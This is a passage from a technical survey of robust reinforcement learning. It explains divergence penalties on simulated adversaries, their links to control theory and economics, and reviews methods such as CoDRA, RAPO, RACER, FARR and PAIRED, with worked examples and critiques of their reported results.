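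Total variation makes the adversary act all or nothing. Moving probability from a state worth $V$ to the worst state gains $V - V_{\min}$ per unit and costs λ per unit, so the adversary moves everything when the gain exceeds the price and nothing otherwise. The soft value is then a nominal average of clipped values:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(V,\; V_{\min} + \lambda)\big]$$

With a total variation penalty, a state's advantage over the worst state counts only up to λ. This formula has no exponential and no logarithm outside the average, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate if $V_{\min}$ is known. If λ is at least the largest possible difference in value, the adversary has no effect.

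For a general φ, a dual formula similar to the KL one exists:

$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{ \eta - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\varphi^*\!\Big(\frac{\eta - V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}, \qquad \varphi^*(y) = \max_t \{ty - \varphi(t)\}$$

It again uses only the nominal distribution, at the cost of one unknown number $\eta$ for each state and action. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, let a second function approximator learn all these numbers together. Their algorithm, RPQ, learns from a fixed dataset of nominal transitions and repeats two fits:

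1. Hold the current value estimate fixed and fit a function $g(s,a)$ that plays the role of $\eta$.
2. Hold $g$ fixed, compute the soft target for each recorded transition, and fit a new value estimate to the targets by least squares.

Panaganti and colleagues prove error bounds that hold for large state spaces. The adversary can't gain more than the largest possible return, so it never chooses a divergence above $1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 at λ = 100 and 100 at λ = 1. The dataset has to cover every state and action that any policy could reach under transitions within the limit. The KL bound contains the same exponential factor as Zhang, Hu and Li's bound. The chi-square and total variation bounds grow only as powers of λ, 1/λ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which suggests that these divergences may be easier to learn with when λ is small.

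Their second algorithm, HyTQ, adds simulated experience to the dataset, which then needs to cover only what the best robust policy would visit. HyTQ handles only total variation, because the same approach with other divergences gave errors that grow exponentially with episode length. It also assumes a fail state, which gives no reward and cannot be left, so that $V_{\min}$ is known to be zero. For every divergence, including total variation, Panaganti and colleagues let the adversary reweight only events that the nominal model allows.

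Panaganti and colleagues also relate λ to the radius ρ of a capped problem. The two move in opposite directions, and for total variation they give λ = 1/ρ. This relation comes from comparing error bounds, where 1/ρ appears in place of λ, and it doesn't make the two problems interchangeable. In the running example, a total variation radius of 0.2 lowers the value from 9 to 7, while λ = 5 lowers it to 4.5. They leave the exact relation for other divergences open.

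*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) assumes that every transition distribution is a weighted mixture of a few shared distributions, and penalizes the adversary for changing those. If one of them describes motion on ice, for example, altering it affects every state and action that gives weight to ice, so the adversary cannot alter each state independently. This partly captures the linked errors that real robots have, provided that the designer knows the mixture weights. The paper's algorithm, R2PVI, learns from a fixed dataset and works with general divergences.

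### Control theory and economics

Control engineers and economists developed the KL penalty before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) studied systems whose true noise distribution is unknown but lies within a limited KL divergence (also called relative entropy) of a nominal one. They presented this limit as the natural extension to random systems of an older limit on the total squared disturbance. Their formulation caps the divergence, and the penalty appears when they convert the capped problem into a risk-sensitive control problem.

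Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics in 2001, to describe people who have a best guess about the economy but don't fully trust it. A person with multiplier preferences judges a plan by

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $u$ is the utility of the outcome, $q$ is the best guess and θ measures trust in it. This is the soft value with θ in place of λ. The two economists also defined a capped version, called constraint preferences. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that applied work uses the penalty because it is easier to handle mathematically. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate several such games to each other and to risk-sensitive control in continuous time. Economists usually choose θ by asking how often a statistician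 would mistake the worst-case model for the best guess, a quantity they call the detection-error probability.

These preferences can describe the behavior in a 1961 experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which color they bet on, but they would rather bet on the known urn. Suppose a winning bet is worth 100, the best guess for the unknown urn is also 50 to 50, and θ = 100. The known urn is worth 50. The adversary may shift the unknown urn's proportions subject to a penalty, which gives that urn a soft value of 38.

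Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, generalized the KL penalty to any suitable cost function $c(p)$. They proved that a person whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if ranking options by the minimum of $\mathbb{E}_p[u] + c(p)$ over distributions $p$. These variational preferences also include the cap, where $c$ is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. Zhang, Hu and Li's general penalty has the same form, applied at every step of a Markov decision process.

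Strzalecki then identified the sure-thing principle as what sets the KL penalty apart within this large class. The principle requires that a choice between two options not depend on outcomes they share. The soft value satisfies this principle because it ranks policies by a nominal average of exponentials. If two policies earn the same when the floor is dry, raising that shared payoff changes both averages by the same amount and can't reverse the ranking. Under a cap, the shared payoff affects how the adversary allocates its radius, so raising that payoff can reverse the ranking.

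Strzalecki's result also makes it possible to measure a person's θ from their choices. Someone with linear utility who pays 7.5 for the gamble, whose expected value is 9 under the best guess, has a θ of about 5. A robot makes no such choices before its designer sets λ, so λ can't be measured this way. In economics, Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2024) brings robust control into statistical decision theory.

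### Other meanings of "soft robust"

Several papers use the term "soft robust" for different objectives. Zhang, Hu and Li take it from robust optimization, where Aharon Ben-Tal, Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown used it in their 2010 paper *A soft robust model for optimization under ambiguity*. That model lets the required guarantee vary smoothly across the uncertainty set, so a decision may perform worse under less plausible distributions. The inequality that weakens as KL grows is a guarantee of this kind, so the two uses are closely related.

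Esther Derman and colleagues used "soft-robust" in a different sense in their 2018 paper *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*. Their method places a probability distribution over the models in the uncertainty set and maximizes the average return, with no adversary or penalty. In the running example, if the chance of the bad outcome is either 10% or 45%, with equal weight on each, the step has a value of 7.25 under this objective. The result depends on the weights, as it does in domain randomization.

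The "soft" in soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for training robots, refers to a bonus for the protagonist's own randomness. Its formula looks like the one for the KL penalty on the adversary because both contain the logarithm of an average of exponentials. But the bonus raises the value of states where many actions are good, while the penalty lowers the value of states where bad outcomes are possible.

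## Penalties and other regularizers for trained adversaries

The KL penalty applies when an adversary changes probabilities. Most trained adversaries choose forces instead, so a designer can penalize the force itself, usually by λ times its square. Solving a one-step problem by hand shows how this penalty changes the protagonist.

### One step of control

A cart is off target by a distance $x$. The protagonist moves it by $u$. The adversary sees that move and pushes the cart by $w$, so the cart ends up at $x+u+w$. The protagonist wants a small final error and a small control effort, and the adversary pays for its push:

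$$\min_u \max_w \; (x+u+w)^2 + u^2 - \lambda w^2$$

For a fixed $u$, the adversary's payoff is a parabola in $w$ whose leading coefficient is $1-\lambda$. If λ is above 1, the parabola opens downward and peaks at

$$w = \frac{x+u}{\lambda-1}$$

Substituting this push into the payoff leaves the protagonist with an ordinary problem:

$$\min_u \; \frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}(x+u)^2 + u^2, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{\lambda}{2\lambda-1}$$

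The adversary's only effect is to increase the weight on the remaining error $x+u$. The protagonist responds with a higher gain $k$, the fraction of the error that it corrects.

| Price λ | Weight on the remaining error | Gain $k$ | Adversary's push | Cost without a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50$x^2$ |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33$x$ | 0.56$x^2$ |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.83$x$ | 0.85$x^2$ |

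At λ = 2, robustness raises the cost without disturbances by 11%, and at λ = 1.1 by 69%. A gain of 0.92 has a lower cost than a gain of 0.5 only if a disturbance pushes the cart away from the target by more than 0.42$x$. A random push that averages zero and doesn't depend on $x$ adds the same expected cost at every gain, so 0.5 is still the best gain. Higher gains help against errors that grow with $x$, such as a cart that drifts outward faster than the model predicts.

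Since the adversary can't do better than its best push, the protagonist also gets a guarantee that holds for every $w$:

$$(x+u+w)^2 + u^2 \;\le\; k x^2 + \lambda w^2$$

### The breakdown price

If λ is below 1, the parabola opens upward and the adversary can raise its payoff without limit by pushing harder, whatever the protagonist does. If λ is exactly 1, the payoff is linear in $w$ and unbounded unless the protagonist sets $u = -x$ exactly. The game therefore has no useful value at λ = 1 or below. In a simulator that caps the force, the payoff stays finite, but when λ is below 1 the adversary pushes as hard as the cap allows, so the penalty no longer restrains it.

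The breakdown happens at λ = 1 because a unit of squared push adds one unit of cost to a cart that starts on target. If the penalty λ is below 1, the adversary gains more from every push than it loses to the penalty. $H_\infty$ control builds on this relation. The square of a controller's worst-case amplification is the smallest λ at which the adversary can't gain by pushing, and $H_\infty$ design looks for a controller that makes this λ as small as possible. If the adversary had to commit to its push first, the game would stay finite down to λ = 0.5, while above λ = 1 the order of moves makes no difference.

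Morimoto and Doya's 2005 paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, uses this game with a value function that includes the size of the disturbance. On a linear version of the pendulum task, their learned controller matched the one from $H_\infty$ theory. On the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, their method handled changes in weight and friction that an ordinary algorithm could not.

If the penalty coefficient λ is above the breakdown value, a solution exists, but training may still fail to reach it. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies linear systems with quadratic costs and finds that RARL's greedy alternation between the agents can easily destabilize the system. Alternation can also fail on the cart when the adversary follows a fixed rule, $w = lx$, and the agents take turns switching to their best replies. Starting from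 a gain of 0.5 at λ = 2, the protagonist's gain goes to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.69, and settles at 0.67. From the same start at λ = 1.1, it goes to 3, −9.5 and 53. The solution exists for every λ above 1, but full best replies reach it only when λ is above 1.5. Small simultaneous steps would reach it in both cases, because the payoff is convex in the protagonist's gain and concave in the adversary's.

### A bonus for holding back

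In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer proposed an early deep learning method that rewards the adversary for restraint. It is sometimes called SC-RARL, for "semi-competitive". They trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. With a zero-sum reward, the protagonist became too conservative, got stuck early at low performance, or overfitted to an adversary that always applied the maximum disturbance.

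Their remedy adds a bonus to the adversary's reward:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -r + r_c$$

The bonus $r_c$ is 3 points per step for each of the two disturbances that stays below its maximum. While the protagonist is weak, small and large disturbances do similar harm, so the adversary uses small ones and collects the bonus. As the protagonist improves, small disturbances stop hurting it, and the adversary has to choose between the bonus and larger disturbances.

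The bonus is all or nothing, so a push at 99% of the maximum gets the same bonus as no push. It restrains the adversary because the adversary draws its pushes from a normal distribution. If the average push is close to the maximum, many of the draws exceed it and lose the bonus.

The size of the bonus also changes which behavior earns the adversary the most reward. Under the paper's reward formulas, a well-driven car earns at most 3.5 points per step, and a car that leaves the road loses 5 points and ends the episode. An adversary that holds back therefore earns at least 2.5 points per step while the car stays on the road, whereas a crash earns it 5 points once. With more than two steps left, it earns more by letting the car continue. A bonus of 3 may thus teach the adversary to make the car drive badly instead of making it crash, although the stated aim was to cause failures with the smallest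 disturbance.

Ma and colleagues combined the bonus with two training methods, RARL's alternation and neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behavior. Only the combination with self-play was consistently robust. The resulting policy never crashed under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a fresh adversary. When the steering responded more slowly or the axle distances differed from those in training, it was safer than a policy from ordinary training and earned only slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarial methods were worse than ordinary training in both safety and reward. Ma and colleagues trained one network per method, so luck may account for some of the ranking.

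Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also drop the zero-sum reward in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, but they focus the adversary's objective on safety-critical events. They constrain the protagonist's updates so that attacks don't make its policy drift, and they report a success rate at least 27.9% above that of earlier methods.

### Constraints on how much the protagonist amplifies a disturbance

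The cart's guarantee suggests another way to stabilize training, which is to require the protagonist to satisfy an inequality of that kind. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, start from the observation that on systems that are hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. They extend the dissipation principle of $H_\infty$ control to Markov decision processes. In its usual form, the principle requires a nonnegative function $\Phi$ of the state, comparable to stored energy, such that at every step

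$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \;\le\; \lambda \|w_t\|^2 - c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cost. The stored energy can rise only by what the disturbance supplies, minus the cost the system incurs. Adding up the steps of an episode cancels the intermediate terms and gives

$$\sum_t c_t \;\le\; \Phi(s_0) + \lambda \sum_t \|w_t\|^2$$

The cart's guarantee is the one-step case, with $\Phi(x) = kx^2$ at the start. A penalty lowers the adversary's reward for strong pushes, whereas this constraint limits the damage a push of any size can do to the protagonist.

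Zhai and colleagues report that their method was more robust in simulation, both to environmental changes and to stronger adversaries. A policy trained in simulation also outperformed a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, on a real quadcopter without further training. That comparison supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because a PID controller involves no adversarial training.

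Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, apply a similar constraint to four-legged robots. Unlike random forces, their learned "disturber" responds to the robot's current state, and they look for pushes that bring the robot to the most unstable state from which it can still recover. To stabilize training, they bound the ratio of the protagonist's cost to the intensity of the forces. They enforce the bound by dual gradient descent, which gives the constraint a weight in the protagonist's objective and raises that weight whenever the ratio exceeds the bound. If a light push causes a high cost, the protagonist's updates therefore put more emphasis on resisting it.

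On real robots, Long and colleagues show the policy withstanding 3- and 5-kilogram balls, pushes from an adult, a greased floor, and someone dragging the robot by the leg on stairs. They also tested a robot walking on its hind legs. Simulator artifacts can't explain these results, but videos of successes don't give a failure rate.

### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

All of these methods require the designer to choose a price, a bonus or a bound. In earlier work, Lee and Lee used a quadratic penalty and adjusted its weight during training. Their 2026 method, CoDRA, removes the penalty and gives both players the ratio

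$$\frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]}$$

The protagonist minimizes it and the adversary maximizes it. Lee and Lee take the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference and gives the adversary the gradient

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

The adversary benefits from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance does. Lee and Lee neglect the protagonist's influence on $J_2$, so the ratio does not change the direction of the protagonist's update. It therefore affects the protagonist only through the disturbances the protagonist faces.

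Taken literally, the objective rewards the adversary for barely pushing whenever the undisturbed cost is positive, because the ratio then grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks. An adversary that barely pushes would turn the method back into ordinary training. For example, the cart at $x=1$ with a gain of 0.5 has an undisturbed cost of 0.5, and the ratio is 2.5 for a push of 1, 61 for a push of 0.1, and about 5,100 for a push of 0.01. Lee and Lee assume that $J_2$ is positive, but this excludes only a disturbance of exactly zero. The problem arises in their own setup, because the random starting position makes the undisturbed cost positive. $H_\infty$ control avoids it by starting the system at rest, where no disturbance means no cost.

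The code contains an offset that changes this. To keep the denominators away from zero, Lee and Lee add 1 to each of them. The adversary's gradient then points in the same direction as

$$\nabla J_1 - \frac{J_1+1}{J_2+1}\,\nabla J_2$$

which is the gradient of an ordinary penalty with price $(J_1+1)/(J_2+1)$. Without the offset, this price would rise to infinity as the disturbance vanished. With it, the price stays finite, and the adversary in effect maximizes $(J_1+1)/(J_2+1)$. For the cart, the best push is then 0.62 instead of nearly zero.

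| Distance from target $x$ | Undisturbed cost at gain 0.5 | Best push with the offset | Price at that push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 51 |

The penalty weight rises when the protagonist is doing badly, so the adversary eases off, and falls toward its breakdown value when the protagonist is doing well. This is a sensible way to regulate an adversary and may explain why the method works, but it comes from the offset as much as from the ratio. Lee and Lee claim that CoDRA needs no trade-off parameter, but the offset is also a setting because its effect depends on the units. If the designer multiplies every cost by 100, the best push at $x=1$ rises from 0.62 to 1.6. The real algorithm averages learned value estimates over many states, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Lee and Lee don't report how hard their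 adversary pushed during training, which would show whether it faded.

They claim no formal guarantee and call the analogy with the $H_\infty$ ratio motivational. The $H_\infty$ ratio is a supremum over all disturbances, whereas their ratio describes one pair of policies.

The table gives average costs on the double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10. The test force is again a constant sideways push.

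| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random force in training) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6, above the training limit of 5 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | 1.28 (random force in training) |
| Light lower link, heavy upper link | 6.17 | 1.65 (action replacement) |

Under a force of 4, CoDRA's policies fell in 8% of episodes, while those of the five main baselines fell in 54% to 100%. The differences up to that force are large compared with the variation between runs. CoDRA's average over masses is not clearly different from that of random-force training, and in the last row CoDRA is significantly worse. On the single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode, CoDRA had an undisturbed cost of 1.91, against 0.59 for RARL, but its results varied too much between runs for the difference to be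 significant. Lee and Lee conclude that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage.

CoDRA updated both players at every step, while the RARL baseline alternated in blocks of ten episodes, so part of the difference may come from the schedule rather than the ratio. The test force was also constant, and nobody trained a new adversary against the frozen policies, so the comparison doesn't measure worst-case performance.

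### A learned price for each state

Imitating a KL cap with a penalty requires a different price in each state. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train a network to supply it. Their adversary doesn't push the robot. It reads the state, and optionally the action, and outputs one number, η, which is the inverse of the price λ. A large η means a strong adversary. The method, RAPO, computes the protagonist's training targets as follows:

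1. Run the protagonist in the nominal environment and record its steps.
2. For each step, sample several possible next states from a group of simulators with different masses, frictions and other parameters, and estimate their values.
3. Let the network propose η, then adjust it by bisection to respect a KL budget ε.
4. Combine the sampled values into a robust value, and use the reward plus that discounted value as the target:

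$$v(\eta) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\eta V(s'_i)}\Big) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}$$

The group of simulators supplies the randomness that a KL penalty needs, because different parameters lead to different next states.

RAPO also changes how often it samples from each simulator. If $h_k$ is the protagonist's estimated value in simulator $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the simulator's original share, the new share is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, and a second KL budget determines β. For example, if three simulators start with equal shares and the policy's values in them are 10, 8 and 4, then at β = 0.25 their shares become 14%, 23% and 63%, a KL divergence of 0.19 from the original shares. RAPO therefore samples hard simulators more often without dropping the easy ones. Since the shares are the same in every state, this part of the adversary is not rectangular.

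As with any KL cap, the correct η is the one that makes $v(\eta)$ largest. But the published loss trains the network that proposes η to make the target small, with a penalty only for exceeding the budget. In the earlier example with outcomes of 10 and 0 and a KL budget of 0.41, the correct η of 5 gives a value of about 5.5. An η of 6 gives 5.4, which agrees with Kim and Sreenath's result that small errors in η matter little. An η of 50 gives −11.6, although no outcome is below 0. The bisection step has to prevent such large errors. If it always returns the η that uses up the budget exactly, the network's proposal has no effect on the target, and it is unclear what the network contributes.

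Kim and Sreenath report that removing the network makes the policies less robust. That version computes η by root finding but stops after a limited number of iterations, so the test compares the network with an unfinished calculation. On Walker2d, they varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value, with five runs per setting. RAPO stayed close to PPO within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2 and kept higher returns outside it. Removing both the network and the reweighting caused the steepest loss.

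Another task was to fly a quadrotor along a set path while it carried a load on a cable. Training used load masses up to 0.25 kilograms and cables up to 0.5 meters. The harder test doubled both maximums and the random forces. EPOpt, one of the baselines, trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn environments.

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, training range (cm) |
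|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO had the lowest error in the harder test and lost almost no performance in the training range. The errors leave out crashed episodes, which makes the methods that crashed look better. The crash rates are less certain. They are reportedly based on 20 episodes, which can't produce a rate of 12% or 16%, so these figures must be either averages over several sets of episodes or mistakes. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%.

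### Penalizing the adversary for risky states

RACER, the 2026 method by Wu and colleagues, charges the adversary for the states it brings about and leaves the force free up to a cap. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s)$$

Each $R_i$ measures how far one quantity is beyond a threshold. For a simulated walker, one term is $\max(0,\, 1.2 - h)$, where $h$ is the torso height in meters. A fallen robot therefore reduces the adversary's reward at every step.

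Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step when it runs well and 0 when it has fallen. Suppose also that the weight on the height term is 1 and a fallen torso is at 0.3 meters. A zero-sum adversary gets −1 per step when the robot runs well and 0 when it has fallen, so its best plan is to make the robot fall. With the height term, the adversary gets −0.9 for a fallen robot and −0.5 for an upright one slowed until it earns half a point per step. Slowing the robot is then the better plan, and the protagonist spends less of its training on the ground. Wu and colleagues also tested the opposite sign, which encourages attacks in risky states, and it destabilized training on the walker. Discouraging those attacks gave higher returns than leaving the risk term out.

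The designer has to choose the risk thresholds for each robot, and some thresholds also penalize the adversary when the robot performs well. The walker's task gives full reward at 8 meters per second, but RACER counts any speed above 2 as risky, which adds to the adversary's incentive to slow the robot down. The training also adjusts the weights $\beta_i$, but Wu and colleagues attribute the updates to "the agent's objective" without saying which agent they mean. The adversary's reward would be highest with every weight at zero, so if its own objective drove the updates, only the constraints on the weights would keep the risk term from disappearing.

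The other component of RACER is a penalty on disagreement between value estimates. RACER's underlying algorithm trains two networks to estimate the same value and uses the lower estimate, which prevents overestimation. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the two disagree more, so the lower one becomes too pessimistic. The penalty is the squared disagreement divided by the average size of the estimates, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The squared disagreement and the main training loss both grow with the square of the reward scale, so the division makes the penalty's relative strength depend on that scale, although it is meant to do the reverse. Multiplying the rewards by 100 makes the penalty 100 times weaker relative to the main loss.

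The sensitivity test suggests that much of the difference in scores is noise. On all four tasks, average scores were highest with a coefficient of 0.0001, lower than with no penalty at 0.001, and higher than with no penalty at 0.01. A real effect of the penalty's strength would be unlikely to reverse twice like this.

After training, Wu and colleagues froze each protagonist and continued training an adversary against it. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over five runs. Wu and colleagues built RACER on QARL, which restrains the adversary by making its choices more random.

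| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Pole on a cart, balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but with five runs each, no gap to the next-best adversarial method exceeds about 1.4 standard errors. It also still caps the adversary's force, at 1 on three tasks and at 0.005 on the pole, where Wu and colleagues lowered the cap to keep the protagonist's policy from collapsing. The risk penalty reduced the adversary's incentive to cause falls, but the researchers still had to choose the cap by hand for each robot.

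## Limiting the adversary to solvable tasks

Force caps need a different value for each robot because a push that barely affects one robot can ruin another's performance. A designer can avoid setting these caps by instead limiting how much a disturbance can lower the best achievable return, which is the return of the best policy for that disturbance. The adversary may then push a hopping robot with any force, whether 3 newtons or 20, only if some policy can still hop well under that push.

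### A threshold on the best achievable return

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a disturbance feasible if some policy can earn at least a chosen return under it. With $\theta$ for the disturbance and $\kappa$ for the threshold, the feasible set is

$$\mathcal{F} = \big\{\theta : \max_{\pi} J(\pi,\theta) \ge \kappa\big\}$$

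Their method, FARR, lets the adversary choose any disturbance but penalizes infeasible ones. The protagonist maximizes and the adversary minimizes

$$u(\pi,\theta) = \begin{cases} J(\pi,\theta) & \text{if } \theta \in \mathcal{F} \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the constant $C$ is larger than any possible return, every infeasible disturbance is worse for the adversary than every feasible one, whatever the protagonist does. Lanier and colleagues use this to prove that an equilibrium of the FARR game is also an equilibrium of the game in which the adversary can choose only from $\mathcal{F}$. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the feasible set in advance. The protagonist can't influence the penalty, so it trains on the ordinary reward.

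They illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a bowl, which the adversary hides in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot can't see where the bowl is and has to decide whether to reach for it. The payoffs below are invented, but the game has the same structure as theirs.

| | Left cabinet | Middle cabinet | Right cabinet (locked) |
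|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the bowl | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary game, the adversary hides the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot learns to do nothing. This is a bad policy if the bowl is always in an accessible cabinet in deployment. With $\kappa = 1$ and $C = 500$, the values Lanier and colleagues use, the adversary loses 500 points for choosing the locked cabinet. It therefore hides the bowl in the middle cabinet, and the robot learns to reach for the bowl.

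### Lava World

Lanier and colleagues also tested FARR on a 5-by-5 grid called Lava World, which has a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal that the protagonist can't see. The protagonist loses 1 point for each step until it finds the goal, and the episode ends after 20 steps. Stepping into lava costs 15 points and ends the episode, even if the goal is there. With a threshold of −10, only goals on the platform are feasible.

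An ordinary zero-sum adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the protagonist learned to jump in immediately. This is the best response to such an adversary, because jumping in loses 15 points and a fruitless search loses 20. Domain randomization produced the same behavior because most of the possible goals are in the lava. FARR's protagonist learned to search the platform and had the highest worst-case return over the feasible goals.

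The protagonist has to randomize its search, because the adversary can place the goal in the last cell of any fixed route. Alternating or simultaneous training can cycle in such games, so Lanier and colleagues used a method called Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which keeps old policies:

1. Measure the return of every saved protagonist policy under every saved disturbance, and enter $C$ wherever the disturbance seems infeasible.
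2. Compute the equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives a probability for each policy and each disturbance.
3. Train a new protagonist policy against the equilibrium mixture of disturbances.
4. Add three randomly chosen disturbances, and train a separate evaluator policy on each to estimate its best achievable return.
5. Repeat, and at the end deploy the equilibrium mixture of protagonist policies, drawing one per episode.

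When all the agents were instead trained together continuously, both FARR and a regret method cycled, and neither got a worst-case return above −9 on the feasible goals.

### Tests on simulated robots

Lanier and colleagues then used modified versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with 200-step episodes. At every step, the simulator pushes the torso horizontally with a new random force between −100 and 100. The forces come from a beta distribution stretched over that range, and the adversary chooses its two parameters. If both parameters are 10, the forces average zero and have a standard deviation of about 22. If the parameters are 10 and 1, the forces average 82 in one direction.

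They set thresholds of −1,000, 0 and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and 200, 400 and 600 on the other two robots. To find out which disturbances were really feasible, they trained seven policies on each of 121 parameter combinations and averaged the results. They then compared the methods by their lowest return over the feasible combinations.

The ordinary zero-sum adversary always chose insurmountable forces, and its protagonists failed to learn. FARR's adversary mixed easily feasible disturbances with ones at the edge of feasibility, and its protagonists did well at all the thresholds. Domain randomization and regret also gave suitable training on Hopper at its highest threshold, 600, and regret did on HalfCheetah at its highest, 1,000. Only the milder forces were feasible at thresholds this high.

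These tests are easier for FARR than RARL's setting would be. The adversary picks a distribution, and the forces don't depend on what the robot is doing, so each disturbance is two numbers. An adversary that reacts to the robot's state, as in RARL, is a policy, and FARR would have to estimate the best return against each such policy.

### What it takes to check feasibility

FARR needs an estimate of the best achievable return for each disturbance. In each round, it trains one new protagonist and three evaluators. On the simulated robots, each protagonist trains for 6 to 7 million steps and the evaluators follow the same procedure, so about three quarters of the training goes to checking feasibility. Each robot experiment took roughly 72 hours.

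If the evaluator learns poorly, a feasible disturbance can look infeasible. FARR then penalizes the adversary for a disturbance the protagonist should have trained against, so tasks that are solvable but hard to learn can drop out of training. The feasible sets used for testing also come from trained policies, so the tests could miss the same tasks.

Lanier and colleagues also list as a limitation that their adversary doesn't learn. It draws disturbances at random, and the equilibrium calculation selects among them. Random sampling works with two parameters but quickly gets worse as more are added. If a disturbance is harmful only when each parameter falls in a particular tenth of its range, random draws find it on average once in 100 tries with two parameters and once in 10 billion with ten.

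Checking disturbances one at a time also doesn't ensure that the whole game is solvable. In the game with two winds, each wind is feasible on its own with a threshold of 8, but no policy that has to handle both can guarantee more than 6.

### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid a threshold by rewarding the adversary for the protagonist's regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return the protagonist gets. To estimate it, their method, PAIRED, trains another agent, called the antagonist, in the same environments:

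$$\text{regret}(\theta) = J(\pi_{\text{antagonist}}, \theta) - J(\pi_{\text{protagonist}}, \theta)$$

In PAIRED, the adversary and the antagonist both try to maximize regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist tries to minimize it. In one example, the adversary places walls in a maze. An ordinary zero-sum adversary walls off the goal, but under PAIRED, blocking the goal earns the adversary nothing because both agents fail equally. It gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

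Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions. Every outcome must count as a success or a failure, the returns within each group must differ by less than the gap between the groups, and a single policy must exist that succeeds wherever any policy can. For example, if successes return 9 to 10 and failures return 0 to 0.5, a policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least 8.5 on that task, while one that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 1. The policy that minimizes the largest regret therefore cannot fail a solvable task.

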